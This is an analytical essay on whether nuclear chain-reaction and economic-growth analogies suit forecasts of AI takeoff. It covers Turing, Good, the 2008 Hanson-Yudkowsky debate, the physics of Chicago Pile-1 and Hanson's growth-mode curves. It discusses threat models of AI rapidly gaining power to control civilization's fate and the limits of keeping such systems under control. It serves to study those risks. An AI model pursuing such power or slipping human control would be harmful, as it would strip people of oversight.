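# Economic and nuclear analogies for AI takeoff: whether they are appropriate

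## What is AI takeoff, and why do people reason about it by analogy?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters expect such a period because AI systems can help with AI research, which produces better systems that then help more. They disagree about how long takeoff would last and what shape it would take, and many argue from one of two analogies. Some compare AI with the world economy, which has grown by compounding across many firms and countries at once and has rarely changed its pace. Others compare it with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away below a certain threshold and grows on its own above it. The forecast can be decades of adjustment or a few days, depending on the analogy and how one uses it.

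Writers define AI takeoff and its speed in different ways. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the discussion, defines it as the period between AI reaching a threshold often described as human-level and AI becoming capable enough to control the fate of civilization. The entry calls a takeoff that lasts years or decades "soft" and the opposite "hard". According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth, calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The funder Open Philanthropy has measured takeoff as the time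 between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them.

These are different quantities, so comparing forecasts across them is risky. The period Open Philanthropy measures ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, so one person could predict three years for the first and three days for the second without contradiction. Christiano's test also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI, so a laboratory could have a vastly superhuman system for some time before output statistics changed.

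Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI contributes to research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly, whether humans still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, whether a system edits its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening. Ord lists AI systems that have found better training algorithms, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helped to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. The existence of recursive self-improvement therefore does not settle whether a takeoff will follow, or what kind.

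### Acceleration, speed and concentration

Discussions of takeoff often run three questions together: whether progress accelerates, how fast it goes, and whether one project pulls away from the rest.

Speed and acceleration are different properties of growth. A quantity that doubles every month grows very fast, but its growth rate is constant, so it is not accelerating in the sense used here. If a quantity's doubling time shrinks from forty years to thirty and then to twenty, its growth is accelerating but still slow. Concentration is separate from both. A whole industry could advance quickly together if its firms copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, and a single firm could monopolize a technology that improves slowly.

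The speed of a takeoff affects how concentrated capability becomes. A three-month lead may be decisive in a takeoff that lasts six months, but it matters little in one that lasts thirty years. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement, by speeding up progress, would widen the gap in capability between a leader and a rival a few months behind. The gap also depends on how much leaks from the leader to the rival in the meantime.

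### Borrowing from known cases

Nobody has watched an AI takeoff run its course, so forecasters can't study past takeoffs the way they study past hurricanes or recessions. Instead, they compare it to something better known.

Every such analogy has a source, the well-understood case, and a target, the case we want to learn about. When a physics teacher explains an electric circuit by comparing it to water in pipes, the water system is the source and the circuit is the target. Pressure corresponds to voltage, and the narrowness of a pipe to resistance. A pupil who knows that a narrower pipe carries less water will correctly infer that a higher resistance lets less current through. The same pupil might also infer that a cut wire spills electricity onto the floor. It doesn't, but the pupil needs to know something about electricity, not just plumbing, to see which inferences to drop.

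An analogy for electrical circuits is easy to check because anyone can cut a wire and see what happens, but nobody has been able to observe an AI takeoff to check analogies for it.

### Turing's pile and Good's explosion

The nuclear comparison is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered an objection that Ada Lovelace had raised a century earlier in writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On this view, a machine responds to an idea that a person injects into it and then goes quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the machine to an atomic pile (the early name for a nuclear reactor) of less than critical size, in which a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large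 enough, the disturbance will very likely keep growing until it destroys the pile.

Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A fairly small proportion are supercritical, and in these a single idea may produce a whole theory made up of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. Animals' minds seemed to him clearly subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

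In Turing's analogy, the source is the pile and the target is a mind, with ideas in the place of neutrons. The number of ideas inside the mind multiplies, but the mind gets no better at having them, so this is a different target from the one later writers had in view. The analogy also has no timescale. Turing's own plan for a thinking machine was to program something like a child's mind and then educate it. A human experimenter would make the improvements, and Turing hoped the experimenter would work faster than evolution had. He described the pile passage and the one after it, which compares the mind to an onion, as "recitations tending to produce belief", not convincing arguments. He wrote that for really satisfactory support, one would have to wait until the end of the century and do the experiment.

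John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb, applied the idea of a threshold to machines that build machines. In a 1949 passage quoted in Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early writing about the risks of AI, he describes a critical level of complexity. Below it, an automaton can only build others simpler than itself. Above it, the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and have greater potential. Muehlhauser judges that von Neumann came very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. That seems fair, because the machines built in each round go on to build the next, whereas Turing's ideas lead to more ideas without improving the mind that has them.

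I. J. Good, a statistician and wartime colleague of Turing's, coined the phrase "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

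Good also thought the step from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence was short. Someone had said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

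The date was wrong, and the argument proves less than the word "explosion" suggests. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task is, by definition, better than everyone at designing machines, so it can design one improved successor. An explosion requires that successor to make a worthwhile improvement too, and so on for many rounds. Good did not argue that the rounds would continue; Ord describes the repetition as implicit in the passage. Good also did not say how long a round would take. In the same pages he imagines a machine that "gradually" improves itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment, which fits an explosion only if the term implies no particular speed. Later writers had to look elsewhere for a rate, or for a reason to expect the rounds to continue.

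### The debate of 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky drew on different analogies when they argued about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom", on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2008. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who had trained in physics and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. By the time it came out, they had also debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to LessWrong.

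By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that long-run historical trends were no more than suggestive. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

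Hanson opened with his own comparison, to Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he ran a skilled team on that principle. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if any group was going to become dominant by using its tools to build better ones, it was this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that no small team can supply them all. Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI "flabbergasting".

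Hanson reasoned from growth modes, long eras such as farming and industry in each of which the economy doubled at a roughly steady pace. He expected another jump like the ones between those eras. The transition would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to month. This is not a slow takeoff, although people who remember him as the economist in the debate sometimes think he predicted one. He put the probability that the series would not continue roughly as it had at between a quarter and a half. He also guessed that the first machine minds would be emulations, working copies of human brains in software, and that they would arrive in two to six decades.

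Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", meaning one that took weeks or hours. He later allowed that his argument would still hold if the increase took two years. He thought human programmers would have to drive the AI's progress until it reached a threshold, after which each improvement would set off more improvements. He illustrated this threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, though he called the analogy inexact. He argued that once an AI applies its abilities to its own design, its progress should either level off or accelerate sharply, and that only a very narrow range of conditions would produce a pace humans find comfortable.

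Yudkowsky wrote that most people who rejected his scenario objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Both men expected a drastic speed-up, but Yudkowsky expected it to happen inside one machine, while Hanson expected it to spread through a whole economy of competing and trading parties, because information leaks, many firms share standards, and firms buy from each other.

The dispute almost immediately became one about method. Within a week of his first post on the subject, Hanson attributed the gap between their odds to the kinds of abstraction each relied on. He trusted concepts that economists had tested over decades on many cases, and he thought Yudkowsky was relying on his own concepts, which hardly anyone else had tried. Yudkowsky answered that an AI rewriting its own thinking contains a feedback loop absent from all past growth, so extrapolating from past growth could not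 constrain predictions about it. He even resisted the suggestion that humanity was already improving itself recursively, saying that inventing agriculture to feed more inventors was different from rewriting your own source code.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky changed his view much. In his closing review, Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, in about a week. He complained that Yudkowsky would accept only the origin of life and the origin of human minds as precedents, and asked why anyone should accept that list. Yudkowsky disputed the figures. He expected that it would take some years to push the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before mastering nanotechnology, and by more afterward. The question about precedents was harder to settle, because no takeoff had happened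 and neither man could show that the other had chosen the wrong ones.

### Two arguments under each label

"The nuclear analogy" and "the economic analogy" are convenient names, but each of them covers two arguments that need different evidence.

The nuclear analogy can refer to a pile going critical, as it did for Turing and Yudkowsky, or to nuclear weapons. The first is about a mechanism in which a process feeds on its own output, and a small change in conditions decides whether it dies away or grows. The second is about a jump in explosive power. The heaviest conventional bombs of the Second World War carried less than ten tons of explosive, while the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. People who cite this jump mean that a technology can advance far beyond its previous trend, and that whoever has it first gains an enormous advantage. Their argument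 doesn't depend on a feedback loop in the research. Physicists did not use small atomic bombs to design larger ones, and the chain reaction inside the bomb implies nothing about the pace of the project that built it.

The economic analogy may refer to the record of past growth, from which Hanson drew his doubling times, or to the equations economists use to explain growth, in which the rate of new discoveries depends on research effort and existing knowledge. During the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that economics mostly treats better technology as coming from outside its models. He withdrew the remark after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to a large literature on where innovations come from.

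Several recent models of takeoff use those equations but replace the researchers with AI systems. Their results may look nothing like economic history. Ord shows that the standard equation gives growth that slows down, continues at a steady rate, or would reach infinity at a finite date, depending on the value of a single exponent. A forecaster who reasons from these economic equations can easily reach a view closer to Yudkowsky's than to Hanson's.

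## How does a nuclear chain reaction work, and what in AI is it supposed to resemble?

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the rarer of the two main forms of natural uranium, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones. This process, called fission, releases energy and two or three new neutrons, some of which may split other nuclei. The rest escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by nuclei without splitting them.

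The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A fission of uranium-235 releases about 2.4 neutrons on average, so k equals 1 if about 41% of those neutrons cause another fission. A pile is subcritical if k is below 1, critical if k is 1, and supercritical if k is above 1.

The value of k depends on the whole arrangement, not just on the uranium. A bigger pile has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes and k is higher. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, so reactor builders surround the uranium with a moderator, such as graphite or water, that slows neutrons down. Cadmium absorbs neutrons, so pushing a cadmium rod into the pile lowers k and pulling the rod out raises it.

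A pile that starts with N neutrons and is left alone has N × kⁿ neutrons after n generations. The number grows if and only if k exceeds 1. Its growth rate depends on both k and the generation time, which is the average time from one fission to the fissions it causes.

### What happens below the threshold

Even in a subcritical pile, uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own, which supplies a steady trickle of neutrons that no earlier fission produced. *Introduction to Water Cooled Reactor Theory with the Micro-Physics Simulator Lite Edition* (2019), a training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives an example in which 100 of these source neutrons join each generation and k is 0.8. The first 100 neutrons produce 80 more, and the next 100 from the source bring the total to 180. The following two generations have 244 and 295. Each increase is smaller than the last, and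 the number per generation levels off at 500.

If a source supplies S neutrons per generation, the total settles at S + Sk + Sk² + … = S/(1−k). A subcritical pile therefore multiplies its source by 1/(1−k), which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. Halving the gap between k and 1 doubles the level at which the pile settles, but the reaction would still die away without the source.

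### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's team built the first pile to pass the threshold in October and November 1942, in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field. They stacked graphite bricks in layers and set lumps of uranium metal and uranium oxide into many of them. According to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the pile had no radiation shielding or cooling system.

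The team needed to predict which layer would make the pile critical. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the center of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 221 at layer 29, 1,360 at layer 45, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54.

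A curve that rises toward infinity is hard to extrapolate by eye, so Fermi instead plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the count. In theory, this ratio would fall to zero at the layer where the pile became critical. It fell from 390 at layer 15 to 70 at layer 45 and 9.5 at layer 54, and the extrapolated curve reached zero at about layer 56. The team stopped building after layer 57.

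Fermi's theory was not good enough to find the layer without those measurements. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official 1945 account of the bomb project, that the pile reached critical size at only three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Earlier experiments on samples of the same materials had given values of k that were slightly too low.

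On the morning of 2 December, the team took out all but one of the cadmium rods and then drew the last one out in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then leveled off. Each step brought k closer to 1, so the count settled at a higher multiple of the source, as the 1/(1−k) formula implies. Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* credits Fermi with correctly predicting every instrument movement. At about 11:30, while the pile was still subcritical, an automatic safety rod went in and shut it down, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

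At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered the control rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the trace on the recorder would keep climbing. The neutron counter clicked faster and faster until the clicks merged into a roar. The physicist Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe, ready to cut a rope and release a safety rod, according to Argonne National Laboratory. The pile reached about half a watt and ran for 28 minutes, until 3:53 according to Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*.

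With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and, by Fermi's figure, the intensity doubled about every minute. In the usual story, it doubled every two minutes, which over 28 minutes makes fourteen doublings, or a factor of about 16,000. That figure may come from a confusion over the "relaxation time" of about two minutes that Fermi also gave. The term normally means the time a quantity takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, but Smyth explained it as the time to double. Or the last rod may still have been partly inside during the first run, which would have slowed the growth. In either case, the intensity took a minute or two to double, slowly enough for people to control the pile by hand.

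### Why the pile was slow

At a k of 1.0006, a neutron population needs about 1,155 generations to double. In a graphite pile, a neutron typically takes about a thousandth of a second to slow down and cause another fission. If every neutron behaved that way, the neutron population in Fermi's pile would have doubled in a little over a second.

The pile was slower because of delayed neutrons. In uranium-235, the fragments of the split nucleus emit about 0.65% of the neutrons when they decay, seconds to minutes after the fission. The IAEA gives an average delay of about 12.6 seconds for these neutrons. Averaged over all neutrons, the delay is 0.0065 × 12.6, or about 0.08 seconds, roughly eighty times as long as a generation without delayed neutrons. At 1,155 generations per doubling, the doubling time is about a minute and a half.

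The agency's formula for a pile slightly above critical gives a figure closer to Fermi's. If a tiny term for the other neutrons is left out, the reaction grows by a factor of 2.7 in a time of (β−ρ)/(ρλ), where ρ is (k−1)/k, a measure of how far the pile is above critical, β is the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, and λ is the decay rate of the fragments that emit these delayed neutrons. With ρ at 0.0006, β at 0.0065 and λ at 0.1 per second, that time is 98 seconds, so the reaction doubles about every 70 seconds.

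Delayed neutrons can slow the whole reaction, even though they are only 0.65% of the total, because the pile cannot sustain itself without them. The other 99.35% are called prompt neutrons. Counting only these, Fermi's pile had a multiplication factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, so any chain of prompt neutrons would die out unless a delayed neutron restarted it. The reaction could therefore grow only as delayed neutrons appeared, and Fermi could keep the power steady by occasionally moving a rod a centimeter or two. With one of the rods a centimeter from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours.

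Once k passes about 1.0065, a threshold called prompt criticality, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, and the delayed neutrons no longer limit how fast it grows. In a graphite pile with a k of 1.0075, the doubling time would be under a second.

Physicists at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, deliberately crossed this second threshold in early 1945. They dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a hole in a larger assembly of the same material, which made the assembly prompt critical for about a hundredth of a second (Frisch 1945, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*). In that time the number of neutrons grew by a factor of up to a trillion, or about forty doublings. One burst heated the uranium by more than six degrees Celsius.

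Once k passes 1, a chain reaction that would have leveled off grows without limit, but the growth can be slow. It becomes too fast for anyone to control only at prompt criticality. Similarly, an AI takeoff could cross the equivalent of k = 1 and still last years. A takeoff that lasts hours would need a counterpart to prompt criticality, or a feedback loop that is very fast from the start.

### Yudkowsky's use of the story

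In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post of 24 November 2008 from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used the story of the Chicago pile as an example of a cycle, a process that feeds its output back into its own input in a repeatable way. Cycles were one of the reasons he listed to expect sudden jumps in the progress of a self-improving AI. Another was cascades, in which one development leads to a different one, as when farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. A third was insight, a piece of knowledge such as Newton's calculus that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve.

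Yudkowsky argued that a cycle can produce sudden change even though the same thing happens in every round, because the outcome can depend on a tiny change in conditions. A pile with a k of 0.9994 is nearly identical to one with a k of 1.0006, but the reaction levels off in the first and keeps growing in the second. For the same reason, a pile with 57 layers behaved very differently from one with 56.

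That is correct about where the two piles end up, but the change at the threshold is less abrupt than it sounds. A pile with a k of 0.9994 multiplies the neutrons from its source about 1,700 times, and one with a k of 1.0006 takes about a minute to double its neutron count, so someone watching the two counters would have to wait a while to tell the piles apart. The threshold could also be seen coming, because the foil counts had nearly tripled between layers 51 and 54.

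Yudkowsky left the "inexact analogy" to self-improving AI as an exercise for the reader, then explained why it was inexact. A programmer, human or artificial, can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, and has to invent a new one each time. Discoveries also differ so much that there is no common unit for counting them. He therefore did not expect an AI to improve along a smooth exponential curve at a rate anyone could calculate. But if improvements triggered further improvements regularly enough, he thought one could ignore the details and ask, "What is the AI's average neutron multiplication factor?"

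"Inexact" understates the problem. In a pile, k is a ratio between two counts of the same kind of event. A change that makes an AI 50% faster and one that makes it 0.1% faster each count as one improvement, so the average number of further improvements that each one leads to means little until someone chooses a unit. Yudkowsky also pointed out that insights don't quite form a repeatable cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's steps to get a calculus twice as powerful. If insights drive much of AI research, a good deal of that research does not work like a pile.

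The analogy works better where there is a natural unit. In the same debate, Yudkowsky gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. Some compilers also make those programs faster. Suppose one works on its own code and becomes 20% faster. It can then do 20% more optimizing in the same time, so the total gain rises to 24%, then to 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%. A subcritical pile with a k of 0.2 follows the same formula, 1/(1−0.2) = 1.25. Later models of takeoff choose their own units and give AI a reproduction number in a similar way.

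Yudkowsky also cited EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. EURISKO could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for revising rules, but it ran out of improvements even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky concluded that its changes had led to too few further changes, so a program can modify itself at every level and remain subcritical.

One reader commented that Hanson would not dispute anything the Fermi story established, and then used the story to argue against Yudkowsky. Others defended Yudkowsky's use of it.

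### Which parts of the pile have a counterpart in AI

Yudkowsky proposed a counterpart for k and, a week later, one for the size of the pile. A neutron follows the same rules in a larger pile but is more likely to hit another nucleus. He thought that an AI improving itself slowly might likewise cross the threshold just by getting more computers. Most of the other counterparts in this table are ones the analogy seems to need.

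| In the pile | Supposed counterpart in AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| One fission | One improvement to an AI system | Partly. Fissions are alike, but improvements differ in size and kind. |
| Neutrons | None | Nothing countable passes from one improvement to the next. |
| k | How much further improvement each improvement leads to | Only once someone has chosen a unit, such as percentage gain in speed. |
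| Outside neutron source | Human researchers | Fairly well, as long as AI progress still depends on their work. |
| Size of the pile | Computing power | Partly. More computing power also speeds up each round, while more uranium mainly changes k. |
| Generation time | Time from one AI system to its successor | Well, except that AI may shorten it. In a pile, physics and materials fix it. |
| Delayed neutrons | Slow steps, such as building chip factories | Uncertain. Slow steps set the pace only if the fast steps cannot sustain progress without them. |
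| Prompt criticality | Progress that sustains itself through fast steps alone | Uncertain, for the same reason. |
| Control rods | None with a known effect | Developers can pause or restrict AI research, but nobody can lower its k by a measured amount. |
| Neutrons that are the same in every generation | None | A better AI may also be better at finding the next improvement. |
| Fermi's plot of the approach to the critical layer | None | Researchers have no agreed quantity that falls to zero at the threshold. |

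The row on delayed neutrons has the most bearing on speed. Delayed neutrons set the pace of Fermi's pile only because the prompt neutrons could not keep the reaction going without them. Similarly, a slow step in making better AI, such as building a chip factory, limits the speed of takeoff only if the faster steps cannot sustain progress without it. Slow factories would hold back AI if better software alone led to ever smaller gains, but not if software improvements could sustain themselves on existing chips. We cannot infer from the physics of uranium which of these is true of AI.

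### Fermi had a theory

Yudkowsky later used the same story to make a different argument in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It begins by describing conditions that would alarm a modern inspector. The pile stood inside a major city with no containment building, and high school dropouts waiting for the draft stacked the bricks. Arthur Compton, the physicist who hosted the project, avoided asking the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse.

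No disaster followed, which the supplement attributes to Fermi's understanding of the reaction. He knew that the process was exponential, what would push it past the threshold, and how the delayed neutrons would slow it down. Inspectors and safety handbooks would have done little to help people who did not know why the bricks were warm. The supplement concludes that AI developers are in that position, because nobody can model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi could model a chain reaction.

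The historical record supports most of this. Smyth quoted a report on delayed neutrons by the physicists Snell, Nedzel and Ibser, dated 15 May 1942, more than six months before the pile ran. But Fermi's own report conflicts with the supplement's account that he held back by bringing k to 1.0006 and not ordering the control rod out any further. He reported that k was 1.0006 with all the cadmium removed, so pulling rods could not have made the pile prompt critical. The team would have had to add several more layers first, so the safeguard was their decision to stop building at layer 57.

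The 0.65% between criticality and prompt criticality is the margin between a reactor that people can control and one they cannot, though the supplement describes it as the margin between a reactor and a nuclear explosion. A graphite pile that went past it would overheat, melt and burn, which would have been catastrophic in the middle of Chicago but is not what happens in a bomb. A bomb needs a k far above the prompt-critical level and a core that stays together while the reaction grows. According to Frisch, even the enriched uranium at Los Alamos would have exploded with the force of only a few ounces of high explosive if the slug had stuck halfway.

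The 0.65% figure illustrates how a technology might have to become powerful before it is useful at all, and then become lethal with only slightly more power. That is possible, but the size of this gap is specific to uranium-235. For plutonium-239, another nuclear fuel, the IAEA gives the share of delayed neutrons as 0.21%, so the gap is about a third as wide. Neither number is evidence about whether AI has such a gap or how wide it would be.

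Yudkowsky and Soares concede that Fermi might have been wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, wrongly thought that one form of lithium in the bomb was inert, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they expected. If the rising intensity in the Chicago pile had set off an unknown effect that raised k to 1.02, the reaction would have doubled about every twentieth of a second, too fast for anyone to put the cadmium back in time.

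The supplement also imagines people stacking the bricks without Fermi's theory. One of them argues that every self-reinforcing process runs into a limit, so adding more bricks must be safe. Another replies that the limit can still be far above the lethal level. When the first complains that scientists can't agree on where the threshold is, the second takes their disagreement as a reason to stop. Both replies are sound if there is a threshold. Readers know who is right because they already know that a pile has one, but people disagree about whether AI does.

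The 2025 argument depends less on AI resembling a chain reaction than the 2008 argument did. In 2008 the pile was supposed to show what shape AI progress might take, which requires AI research to behave somewhat like a chain reaction. In 2025 it mainly serves to contrast what Fermi knew with what AI developers know. That contrast holds even if nothing in AI resembles k, so someone could accept it fully and still expect a slow takeoff.

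### The jump in explosive power

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), a short post by AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace, distinguishes the jump in explosive power from the pile going critical. Grace notes that as late as 1940, no explosive was even twice as powerful as TNT. By 1945 the strongest was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful. Few technologies have improved so abruptly, so people who have heard AI compared to nuclear weapons might expect AI to improve just as abruptly.

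Grace argued that this does not follow, because Yudkowsky's analogy is about a single pile passing its critical point, while the jump in explosive power came from replacing chemical reactions with nuclear ones. Older explosives also used chain reactions, but nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and there is no natural alternative in between. According to Grace, the jump from chemical to nuclear reactions "has no obvious analog in AI".

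Grace also considered whether the threshold in the pile explains the jump in the technology, but it can account for only a tiny part of it. A bomb needs a critical mass of uranium before it works at all, which may be why nobody built weak nuclear weapons first. But nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if the power of nuclear weapons had risen gradually over those years, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

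Fermi's counts rose almost 300-fold between layer 15 and layer 54, while the pile was still subcritical, so she was not quite right that little happens as one adds material until the pile reaches a critical mass. This does not affect her main argument.

The speed gap between neurons and computer chips could be compared to the energy gap between chemical and nuclear explosives, but it has not produced a similar jump in AI's abilities. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while chips run through billions of cycles. That is a difference of more than ten million times, larger than the jump in explosives. AI systems have run on fast chips for decades, and their abilities have passed through many intermediate levels, whereas explosives went from chemical to nuclear with nothing in between. For the chips' speed to produce a comparable jump, AI would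 have to go from being of little use to matching human thought in one step.

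## What would the history of economic growth predict for AI?

In the 2008 debate, Hanson forecast that the world economy would come to double in a week to a month. The forecast goes back to a paper he had started ten years earlier, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). The paper uses 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, covering the last two million years. Most came from the economist Brad DeLong, who had worked out the older ones from population estimates. Hanson looked for a small number of exponential curves that would reproduce the 54 estimates.

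He assumed that a new growth mode starts as such a tiny part of the economy that it has no visible effect on the total for a long time. It keeps growing at its own pace, and once it makes up most of the economy, the whole economy grows at that pace. Farming overtook hunting in this way around 5000 BC, and industry has been overtaking farming for the last few centuries.

Hanson fitted two versions of his model. One adds up four exponential curves. The other, which he preferred, uses three curves and an extra parameter for how gradually each takes over from the last.

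| Era | Doubling time with three curves | Doubling time with four curves |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 3 weeks to 4 years |

The bottom row assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as one of the earlier ones. With three curves, farming cut the economy's doubling time from 224,000 years to 909, a factor of about 250, and industry cut it to 6.3 years, a factor of about 145. Hanson also counted an earlier speed-up. The largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years, and the hunting economy grew about 150 times as fast as that. Dividing 6.3 years by these three factors gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks.

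Hanson gave an example in which a new growth mode, with the economy doubling every 2.3 weeks, first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he wrote that even if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first unusual growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. Hanson's forecast is about a switch between growth modes, while people who associate economics with a slow takeoff usually have in mind the growth of recent decades, which all took place within one mode.

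### How firm the number is

Hanson called the three-curve estimate "remarkably precise" because its three results are so close together, but that closeness depends on choices he made before doing the division. The four-curve version fits the data nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but it splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps of about 15-fold and 4-fold. If the next jump is like one of those, the economy will take one or four years to double, instead of weeks.

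The starting point of 6.3 years is also doubtful, because world output has never doubled that fast. The three-curve version treats the economy of 2000 as partway through a slow changeover, with a doubling time of about 15 years and falling. But the doubling time has not fallen since then, as world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020).

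Hanson's published estimates of the next doubling time have varied. His first announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave between one month and four years, and his essay *Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2006) gave seven to sixteen days. The IEEE Spectrum article used rounder figures, with a 250-fold speed-up for farming, a 60-fold speed-up for industry and a current doubling time of 15 years. These imply that the next doubling time would be three weeks to three months. The article instead gives a week to a month, which roughly fits the older starting point of 6.3 years.

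Only two of the speed-ups, farming's and industry's, are changes from one human economy to another. The 2008 figures give a next doubling time of three months if we use only industry's speed-up, and three weeks if we use only farming's. Two cases are too few to tell us how much a third could differ. If the logarithms of speed-ups follow a bell curve, a standard 90% prediction interval from the values 60 and 250 runs from a twentyfold slowdown to a 300,000-fold speed-up. The record is a reason to take a large jump seriously, but it gives hardly any reason to expect a doubling time of weeks instead of years.

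The date of the next transition is even less certain. If each mode enlarges the economy by about the same factor, the three-curve version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Both years had already passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. He also checked what each version would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-curve version predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the three-curve version predicted 22-fold. His preferred version, which gives the doubling time of about two weeks, did worse on this test.

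### Why the next mode might be AI

These curves don't show that AI will be the next growth mode, so Hanson argued for that separately. He reasoned that even a large improvement to one small sector cannot transform the whole economy. He thought even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of manufacturing equipment. Labor is different because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

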